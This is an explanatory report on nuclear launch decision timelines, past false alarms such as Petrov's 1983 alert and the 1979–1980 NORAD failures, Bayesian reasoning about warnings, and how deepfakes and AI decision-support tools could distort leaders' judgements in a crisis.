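# Deepfakes, AI decision support and the risk of nuclear misjudgement

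## How does a warning become a decision, and how long does it take?

A nuclear misjudgement is a decision about nuclear weapons that rests on a false belief or too little thought. A leader might launch weapons in response to an attack that is not happening, or mistake a rival's exercise for preparations to strike. Artificial intelligence can affect this risk in two ways. Forged video, audio and images can change what leaders and their advisers believe, and software that sorts and interprets information can change how quickly they make judgements and on what basis. Where either could do harm depends on how leaders reach a nuclear decision. This section starts with the United States because its government has published a good deal about its procedures.

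### Who decides, and through what

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. It covers who may decide and how the decision becomes an order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, software and procedures through which people carry out NC2. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan points out that many ordinary military sensors and networks not counted as nuclear also feed into these systems.

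US doctrine, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* sets it out, gives the whole apparatus five functions:

- force management: assigning, training and maintaining the nuclear forces;
- planning: drawing up and revising plans for using them;
- situation monitoring: gathering and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces and about events of interest;
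- decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons;
- force direction: putting a decision into effect, including a decision to stop.

Situation monitoring draws on field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources as well as sensor data, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). The official list of functions varies slightly. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review makes detecting and characterising an attack a separate function.

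In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the first written form of this power to a National Security Council paper of 1948; the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may ask for advice, but the advisers must then pass on and carry out the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. The defence secretary's only role is to give advice if the president asks for it, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, although many people believe the secretary must confirm the order.

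### One warning, minute by minute

Suppose Russia launches land-based missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of their exhaust, and ground radars detect the missiles later, in mid-flight. The Department of Defense divides what happens next into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Staff combine the sensor data with intelligence and speak to the sensor sites to check that the reports are valid. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then judges whether North America is under attack. That judgement goes to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference call.

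Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should confirm an attack warning. An unusual reflection of sunlight might look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it should not also produce a radar track. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute obtained a partly censored Strategic Command instruction from 2011 that shows why one sensor is not enough. The command has to distinguish launches from aurora, solar glare and interference. Its staff can reduce false reports at the risk of missing launches, but they can never eliminate false reports. Hayes (2026) explains in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that US commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed for short-range missiles in a regional war, but require warning of an attack on the United States itself to be unambiguous.

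Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades arguing that the system was too fast, produced the fullest public timetable. The middle column below gives his estimates for a Russian land-based missile, from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). That paper has no submarine version, so the right-hand column applies the same timings to a 15-minute flight, the time he gives elsewhere for a missile from a submarine stationed well forward, and shows how many minutes would remain before it landed.

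| Step | Land-based missile: minutes after launch | Submarine missile: minutes left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the exhaust plume | 1 | 14 |
| Warning teams report their initial confidence | 4 | 11 |
| Staff notify the president and call advisers | 4 to 9 | 11 to 6 |
| Head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 6 to 5 |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | 10 to 15 | 5 to 0 |
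| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | 5 to none |
| President chooses and gives an identifying code | 17 to 17.5 | none |
| Pentagon war room writes and sends the order | 18 to 20 | none |
| Crews authenticate the order and ready the missiles | 20 to 22 | none |
| US land-based missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | none |
| Incoming warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 | 0 |

Official sources broadly describe the sequence of steps, but not how long each one takes. The Department of Defense, for example, describes its four warning steps without giving times. Flight times are the most reliable figures because they follow from distance and speed. A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from the far side of the planet and about 15 from a nearby submarine. Hays gives the same range for intercontinental attacks.

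How long the president would have to think is much less settled, though all the estimates cited here are under 15 minutes. Blair gave several figures. The Japan Times (2017) reported his estimate as 10 minutes at most. In 2018 he wrote that staff might cut the briefing to 30 seconds and press the president to decide in six minutes or less, and the 2019 timetable allows seven. He wanted to abolish the posture that creates the deadline, which is a reason to treat his lower figures with some caution. An issue brief from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the time at 12 minutes at most. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, subtracts the time that staff need to establish that an attack is under way, and is left with two or three minutes at best.

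The table also shows that the president would be called before dual phenomenology was possible. The call comes between minutes 4 and 9, and the radars detect nothing until minute 10 at the earliest. The first conversation, including the briefing on how to strike back, would therefore rely on satellites alone. Hays, too, thinks that indications from the current infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president. If radar confirmation came at minute 15, the president would have two minutes left to decide, knowing that the two kinds of sensor agreed.

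The sequence would probably run faster than the submarine column implies. The United States built coastal radars in Massachusetts and California specifically to detect submarine-launched missiles, so confirmation would probably come sooner, and staff would hurry. On Blair's most hurried figures, a president who came on the line at minute 4, heard a 30-second briefing and deliberated for six minutes would decide at about minute 10 or 11. Blair estimated in 2018 that the land-based missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after an order, which brings the total to roughly minute 15, the moment of impact. The silos might be hit slightly later than the coast because they lie deep inland. On these numbers, the missiles could only just launch in time, and a few minutes spent looking for a missing adviser would make the launch too late.

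Blair wrote that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. That left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, whose job in the conference is to explain the strike options.

### Where the deadline comes from

The hurry is a consequence of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead lands. Silos are fixed targets, and an adversary knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Submarines at sea do not have this problem. Blair observed that a decision to retaliate could in theory take days or weeks, because a submarine force can wait for orders for months. What the timetable measures, then, is how long the president has in which to use the silo missiles before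 losing them. (The vulnerability of the command system, and of the president personally, adds to the pressure.)

The US government does not say how firmly it relies on launch on warning. Hays lists three possibilities: firing on warning, firing after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before responding. US plans contain elements of all three, and the government keeps the mixture vague to leave adversaries unsure. Hays uses "launch under attack" to mean firing after the first detonations, while Lewis uses it to mean firing before the incoming missiles have destroyed their targets, which this report calls launch on warning.

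Officials and their advisers have argued about the posture for half a century. The National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents, records that the physicist Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the press. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, makes the present-day case that the option helps the land-based force survive and discourages an enemy from seriously contemplating a first strike. The opposing case concerns the option's effect on the president. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

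This seems to matter more for misjudgement. A president can always decline to fire, but everyone else on the call has rehearsed a script in which the president says yes. Anyone who wants to stop and ask whether the warning is real has to go against that expectation.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia's position is closest to the American one. Missiles between the two countries take about as long in either direction, the decision belongs to the president, and published Russian policy lists reliable information about incoming ballistic missiles as one of the conditions for nuclear use. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system with no US counterpart, known in the West as the Dead Hand. It was designed to get a retaliatory order to the forces even if an attack has killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cites it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes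 and AI* as a reminder that automation in this field is not new.

In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can authorise a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). China has about 600 warheads, compared with some 3,700 in the US arsenal. For decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so its leaders did not have to decide within minutes. The Pentagon reports that China is now moving towards launch on warning. If so, its leaders, like those of the US, will be able to launch before incoming missiles land but will have only minutes to decide.

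India and Pakistan share a border, and Hays puts the warning from regional missiles at "only minutes", too short for anything like the American sequence. On paper, India does not need to decide that quickly, because its 2003 doctrine promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation and gives the decision to a political council under the prime minister, which can meet after an attack. Pakistan has made no such promise. Its National Command Authority, a group of civilian and military leaders chaired by the prime minister, would make the decision. The hardest choice would probably come while Pakistan was losing a conventional war, with no incoming warhead limiting the time to decide.

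### Do hypersonic weapons cut the time to single digits?

Many writers say that hypersonic glide weapons have made all these numbers obsolete. A rocket boosts such a weapon to great speed, and it then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. According to the article in AI Frontiers, leaders used to have 15 to 30 minutes, but a hypersonic weapon leaves them with fewer than ten. The article concedes that these weapons are not substantially faster than intercontinental missiles, and attributes the lost time to late detection.

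Glide weapons shorten the warning from radar, but over intercontinental distances the first warning should come as early as it does for ballistic missiles, about half an hour before impact. A glide weapon still needs a rocket to launch it, and an infrared satellite sees the rocket's hot plume about a minute after launch. Radar can detect a ballistic missile from very far off because the missile climbs more than a thousand kilometres. A glider at a height of 50 kilometres stays below the radar's horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away, and at five kilometres a second it covers that distance in under three minutes. It can also turn, so even a perfect view of the launch does not show where it will land.

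So for a country with good satellites, a long-range glider barely shortens the warning time but greatly delays confirmation. The president would hear of a launch at the usual time but might not get confirmation from a second kind of sensor until the last few minutes, leaving little time to decide before the silos are hit. The United States is adding satellites that can follow gliders in flight, which should restore some of what the radars lose. The single-digit figure holds for weapons fired from close by, but at that range an ordinary ballistic missile also leaves only minutes. It also holds for a country without satellites that can see the launch, since its first warning would come from radar.

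### Decisions that take days

A surprise attack is probably not the typical case, though it gets most of the attention, partly because the time available for a decision can be estimated. Shanahan notes that launch on warning may leave leaders only minutes to decide, but that in other circumstances they may have days or weeks. A president considering whether to use nuclear weapons first, or how to respond to a single detonation on a distant battlefield, could hold many meetings, call allies and ask the intelligence agencies to recheck their findings.

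Events over the preceding days would usually shape even a decision made in minutes. Hays's scenario for testing the US system starts with months of cyberattacks and attempts to manipulate public opinion. Diplomacy between Russia and NATO then collapses, and Russian mobile missiles disperse before satellites register ambiguous heat signatures. By that stage, everyone on the conference call has a view about whether Russia is likely to attack. Each person's prior, the probability they give to an attack before the latest evidence arrives, would come from intelligence reports, diplomatic cables, conversations with allies and television. A president who had spent a week waiting for war might take a faint signal for the start of it, while one who had expected a quiet morning would see the same signal as a probable fault.

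AI could therefore interfere with both the beliefs that people bring to a warning and the speed at which they have to act on it. A deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to pass for a real recording, affects those beliefs. Shanahan's example is a fabricated statement by a senior political or military leader during a crisis. Such a forgery produces no exhaust plume or radar track, so it could not by itself satisfy the two-sensor rule. But it could raise the probability that the people who interpret the sensors assign to an attack before they see a warning, and in a slow crisis there may be no sensor evidence to weigh against the forgery.

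A decision-support tool is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe NORAD's Pathfinder as combining data from more than 300 sensors that used to sit in separate systems, so that operators can assess threats faster. Such tools primarily affect the pace of decisions. Vaddi hopes quicker detection would give the president the minutes saved, but commanders might also come to expect an answer sooner. The tools also affect beliefs, because software that ranks evidence influences which evidence a busy person looks at. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that software helped shape the information in front of them.

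## Why did past false alarms not lead to nuclear war?

Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times, and no leader has launched a weapon in response. In most known cases, the staff on duty could check the alarm against another source, which showed no attack, and few of them expected an attack that day. Historians know enough about five of these alarms to say what the system reported and what showed that the alarm was false. They disagree about how close some of the alarms came to causing a war, and popular accounts tend to be more frightening than declassified ones.

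### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the US radar station at Thule, in Greenland, detected the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. The station had been in service for less than a week. Its radar swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one above the other, and a computer estimated a missile's path from its passage through them. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, records that the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one. A missile would cover that gap in a minute or two. The computer predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. It is unclear how long they were in doubt.

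Thule did not yet have the tracking radar that was supposed to filter out false alarms. Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer and then had to deal with false alarms from vehicles driving near the antennas and from satellites passing overhead.

Other accounts make the night sound much worse. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, though that figure may only be what the top alarm level was supposed to mean. A television re-creation described in Time showed more than a hundred unknown objects on NORAD's screens, whereas a press report from the early 1960s, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, describes the moon causing a warning of one missile. Popular versions also mention that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United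 Nations General Assembly. That was a good reason to doubt the warning, but Ray attributes the staff's judgement only to the missing impact predictions.

### Two failures inside NORAD

The next two alarms started in NORAD's own computers. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Technicians were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. This account comes from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects the usual explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had wanted a separate computer for such tests but had not received the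 money.

The false attack was convincing because its designers had made it look like a real one. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that it did not seem to be a local glitch because it appeared in more than one place. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says NORAD needed six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. By then missile crews had gone on high alert and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

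The 1980 false alarm had a more trivial cause, a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, reconstructed the result minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Washington time, a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first report, SAC sent its bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones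 that had supposedly already landed. SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

Hart and Senator Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), says that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce and differed from one command post to the next. Every false report had come over the circuit from NORAD, and none directly from a satellite or radar. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. Three days later, the fault happened again while they were trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time.

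Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at each step. Podvig is less reassured, because officers at SAC and the Pentagon gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though the satellite and radar data they received directly showed that nothing was coming. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer convened a more senior conference, which led a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. The senators describe that conference as a way of ending the incident, which Podvig finds far too generous. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a bare number. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its answer.

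A telephone call that night, if it happened as described, is harder to reconcile with the senators' confidence. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dated the call to the 1979 alarm, as did the National Security Archive in 2012. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places the call on 3 June 1980. Kimball's date fits the hour of the call, and the missile numbers are close to those on SAC's screen. If that date is right, Brzezinski was preparing to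 recommend retaliation over a report that the officers handling it already disbelieved.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, five in total according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not show the launches. After about five minutes, according to the Washington Post's 1999 account, Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

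Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, uses an interview with Petrov to explain this judgement. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and the satellite system was new and known to be unreliable.

Podvig considers it very unlikely that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. Bruce Blair thought they would have, and many people believe that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. But the alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, so Petrov was not the only person who could have caught the mistake. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which opens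 the channels for a launch order without giving one. Podvig relies on memoirs and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents on these incidents are available. His case still seems stronger, because it is based on how the system worked, while Blair's depends on a guess about how frightened leaders would have behaved.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range looked to the radar crew like those of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the crew.

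EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says on a history page that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack" and that the tension lasted a few minutes. President Boris Yeltsin encouraged this version by announcing the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to speak to his commanders. Podvig doubts this version because no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. It is also uncertain what ended the alarm, but presumably the radar crew kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was heading towards the North Pole. In any case, a warning of a single missile would have been a weak reason to expect a war in 1995, when relations between Russia and the West were fairly good.

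### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief, can put Petrov's reasoning in numbers. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the attack is real than if it is not.

When attacks are very rare, an alarm can be almost certainly false even if the sensor is very good. Suppose a hypothetical sensor alarms in 99% of real attacks and in 1% of other cases, so its likelihood ratio is 99. Suppose also that the prior, the chance of an attack before anyone sees the alarm, is 1 in 10,000. A million such occasions would include 100 real attacks, and the sensor would alarm in 99 of them. It would also alarm in 9,999 of the 999,900 occasions with no attack. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would therefore be real.

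A second sensor that is just as accurate and fails for unrelated reasons would confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both sensors signal an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore about 50%. The table compares these results with those for a prior of 1 in 100, which might represent a severe crisis.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with one hidden source |
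|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

A sensor's silence is also evidence. If a sensor stays silent in 1% of real attacks and 99% of other cases, its silence divides the odds of an attack by 99, which exactly cancels one alarm from an equally accurate sensor. The two NORAD incidents ended in roughly this way. The displays showed an attack, but the satellites and radars detected none, so the officers had about as much reason to expect an attack as they had before the alarm.

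Petrov believed a surprise attack was unlikely, so his prior was low. His other two reasons concerned the likelihood ratio. A real attack would hardly ever consist of five missiles, while a faulty new satellite system might easily report five, so the alarm was much weaker evidence of an attack than a report of a thousand missiles would have been. The jumbled numbers in 1980 also looked more like a fault than an attack. The 1979 simulation looked like a real attack, so it could only be identified as false by checking the sensors.

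Anything that falsely raises the prior can therefore make an ordinary sensor error convincing. With the same sensor and the same alarm, the chance of an attack is 1% on a quiet day and 50% in the crisis. If a forged report persuaded officers to raise their estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it would affect their conclusion as much as a second sensor sounding the alarm. When a crisis really has made war more likely, it is correct to take the alarm more seriously. Podvig thinks a low prior protected people in the past. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss an alarm that came without either. The political scientist Scott Sagan has similarly argued that if the American alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or worse.

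### Two reports from one source

The last column of the table concerns whether the two reports are independent. If both come from the same faulty computer, the second adds no information, and the chance of an attack stays at 1%. A person or program that treats them as independent will wrongly estimate it at 50%.

In 1979, officers at several command posts saw the same apparent attack, and their agreement looked like confirmation, but all of them were seeing test data from one computer. In 1980, a faulty chip inserted 2s at random, so the command posts received different numbers and the officers became suspicious. A fault that sent the same wrong number to everyone would have been more dangerous. The Soviet Union had a similar incident in January 1978, when the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the computer in training mode to demonstrate it to a visiting party official, without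 telling headquarters. The resulting alarm of a Chinese missile attack reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

Even a small overlap in what causes two sources to give false alarms removes most of the benefit of having a second source. Suppose that one in ten false alarms has a cause that sets off both sensors in the example, while the rest are unrelated. Two alarms then mean an attack about 8% of the time, compared with 50% if all false alarms were unrelated. Dual phenomenology guards against this, but it cannot help if the data from both sensors pass through one computer before reaching the decision-maker.

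The repairs after June 1980 addressed this weakness. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Pentagon also arranged for the separate test computer that NORAD had lacked in 1979.

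### The cost of missing a real attack

Engineers could eliminate nearly all false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors would then miss more attacks. If the sensor in the example had a false alarm rate of only 0.1% and caught 90% of attacks, a single alarm at the low prior would mean about an 8% chance of a real attack instead of 1%, but the sensor would miss one attack in ten instead of one in a hundred. Requiring two independent sensors to agree is a better trade-off. At their original settings, both would alarm in 98% of attacks and in only 0.01% of other cases, but waiting for the second sensor would take extra minutes.

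Senators Hart and Goldwater described the balance between overreacting to false alarms and missing a real attack as a continuing problem. Their figures show that NORAD rarely escalated warnings. Between January 1979 and June 1980, its staff and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about signals that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents went on to a conference of more senior people, and none reached the president. The senators also worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system before a real attack, leaving the staff searching for a fault while the missiles were in flight.

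The harm from a missed or late warning depends on how a country plans to use warnings. A country that relies on launch on warning could lose its silo missiles if it hesitates. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate after the first explosions, so it did not have to act on a doubtful warning. Podvig regards this posture as perhaps the most important reason why Soviet false alarms stayed harmless. Some American officials wanted similar caution. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, William Odom, a White House aide who later worked on the 1980 alarms, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify a rapid launch.

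Precautions short of a launch can also be risky. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's order to start the bombers' engines prudent, because aircraft on the ground have very little time to escape, and SAC could and did reverse it. But the other side may detect such precautions. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could only say they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good.

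### How much was luck?

Nobody knows the true prior, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed country. The 1 in 10,000 used above could be a hundred times too high or too low, so the rule is more useful for comparing situations than for estimating the actual odds of an attack.

The good record is also weak evidence that false alarms are safe. If each of these five alarms had carried a 13% chance of war, the world would still have had an even chance of getting through all of them without one. The record also suffers from selection bias, because there might be no historians to study these cases if one had led to nuclear war. The details of the cases are more reassuring. In 1960, 1979 and 1980 the warning staff had good reasons to disbelieve the alarms within minutes, and Soviet procedure required further steps between the alert on Petrov's screen and a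 launch. It would be hard to argue that any of the five carried a risk as high as 13%. But they are only the alarms that historians know about, and none of them came at the height of a confrontation. False warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 remained virtually unknown for many years.

Some of the circumstances that helped can change. Soviet operators doubted their equipment partly because it failed so often, and people who use a more reliable system may be slower to doubt it when it is wrong. Podvig judged in 2025 that hostility between the United States and Russia was more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Russia's published doctrine now allows for launch on warning, although he thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep adversaries guessing.

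## How could a fake mislead the people who decide?

A cloned voice is not enough to launch a nuclear weapon, at least in the United States, because an impostor would also need the president's unique codes. The president carries these on a card, nicknamed the biscuit, and must use them to prove their identity to the Pentagon before giving a launch order. The missile crews then authenticate the order they receive. According to the online magazine Coda Story, the last step in an underground launch centre requires the correct codes and two people acting together.

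But the codes only confirm who is giving the order. A president who believes a forgery will use the right code, and the crews who receive the order do not see the evidence behind it. A fake would therefore do its harm before the order is given, while officials are still working out what is happening.

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Erin Dumbacher describes how US officials use both classified and unclassified sources to try to verify a threat when the warning system detects one. They might check satellite data for activity at known military sites, go through foreign leaders' recent statements, and search social media and foreign news for context and accounts from the ground. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then choose what to tell their superiors and how to present it. An outsider would find it very hard to alter the government's own satellite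 data, but generative AI is good at imitating statements, news reports and eyewitness posts.

Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries that even a brief deception could be disastrous, because the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and may have only minutes to decide. She adds that President Trump looks at deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them. She suggests that a deepfake could lead an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on US allies. These examples are more plausible than her other suggestion, that a deepfake could convince a leader that a first strike is under way, because sensors would detect a real test or exercise and the deepfake would only have to make it seem hostile.

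### A call from the wrong person

The most direct method is to impersonate a leader or official on a call to a foreign counterpart. The caller says something that changes what the listener expects, perhaps that an ally has decided to act alone. The listener tells colleagues, and they all interpret the next piece of evidence with the call in mind. The Brookings report *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that nearly any party to a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's political and military leaders.

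Diplomatic routine is the main protection against impersonation. Staff on both sides usually arrange a call between heads of government, and interpreters and note-takers listen in. An impersonator would have to get past the staff and then hold a conversation, possibly with someone who knows the real person well. Calling back on a known number would expose most attempts. Junior officials have less protection, but one who was fooled would still have to persuade more senior people before the deception mattered.

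A crisis weakens this protection because arranging a call properly takes time. Officials may resort to mobile phones and messaging apps, and they are less suspicious of a call when they have been hoping for one. A hoaxer can exploit this without AI. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller apparently reached Pakistan's president by posing as India's foreign minister.

### A public fake and the demand for an answer

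A fake can also put pressure on a leader who does not believe it. Suppose a video seems to show a rival country's president threatening a nuclear strike. Journalists, legislators and allies ask what the government will do, and the leader orders a show of force to avoid looking weak. The rival president, who never made the threat, sees only the show of force.

In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Sylvia Mishra quotes the computer scientist Hany Farid, who worries about a fake recording of a world leader announcing a nuclear launch. Mishra thinks such a video would spread uncertainty even if experts quickly exposed it. She also writes that during the India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019, leaders in both countries used Twitter to rally support and then felt compelled to manage their publics' expectations.

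Journalists and social media companies can slow the spread of a fake, and the supposed speaker can deny it. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* urges social media companies to include nuclear emergencies in their crisis plans, citing the false missile alert that frightened Hawaii in 2018. But a denial has to reach the people who saw the fake. Domino Theory's *China seeks to shape the cross strait battlefield through cognitive warfare* describes how China could prevent that by spreading a fake video of Taiwan's president offering to negotiate or saying that nobody is coming to help, then cutting off the island's electricity and internet. The immediate danger is that Taiwan's people would lose heart, but officials in Washington might also have trouble finding out whether the statement was real.

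Public pressure seems more likely to start or widen a conventional conflict than to cause a nuclear launch directly. A leader who wants to look strong has many options short of nuclear weapons, and the public would have no time to demand anything in the minutes after a missile warning. But the pressure could create a crisis in which a later false alarm looks believable.

### Forged evidence in an intelligence report

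Intelligence analysts use a lot of public material, including commercial satellite images. A forged image of missile launchers leaving their base might first appear on an obscure account. If independent analysts discuss it and a news site reports the discussion, a tool that merges public and secret information may collect all of these items. A government analyst would then see several sources that seem to agree, although they all depend on one forgery. Officers had the same problem in 1979, when they watched the same false attack on different screens.

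Stanford University researcher Herbert Lin argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026) that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often more than traditional intelligence does. That is a strong claim, and outsiders can't easily check it because they rarely see crisis briefings. Mishra adds that altered data might cause an algorithm to misclassify its input, and that a fake might enter a classified feed. Classified feeds are much harder to access, but their readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

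A government with its own satellites can check whether the launchers at the same base have moved. That may take hours if no satellite is overhead or cloud covers the site, and a leader may want an answer sooner. Pakistan and North Korea have few satellites and would find it harder to check.

An American mistake in the spring of 2026 involved no forgery, but it suggests how far a false report could get. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air before officials looked at the report more closely.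 A forgery included in such a report would look just as official.

### More than analysts can check

Fakes can cause trouble even if analysts never believe any of them. Lin describes an information environment full of false leads plausible enough that analysts must take them seriously. A skilled person has to spend time checking each fake, even though producing another takes almost no effort.

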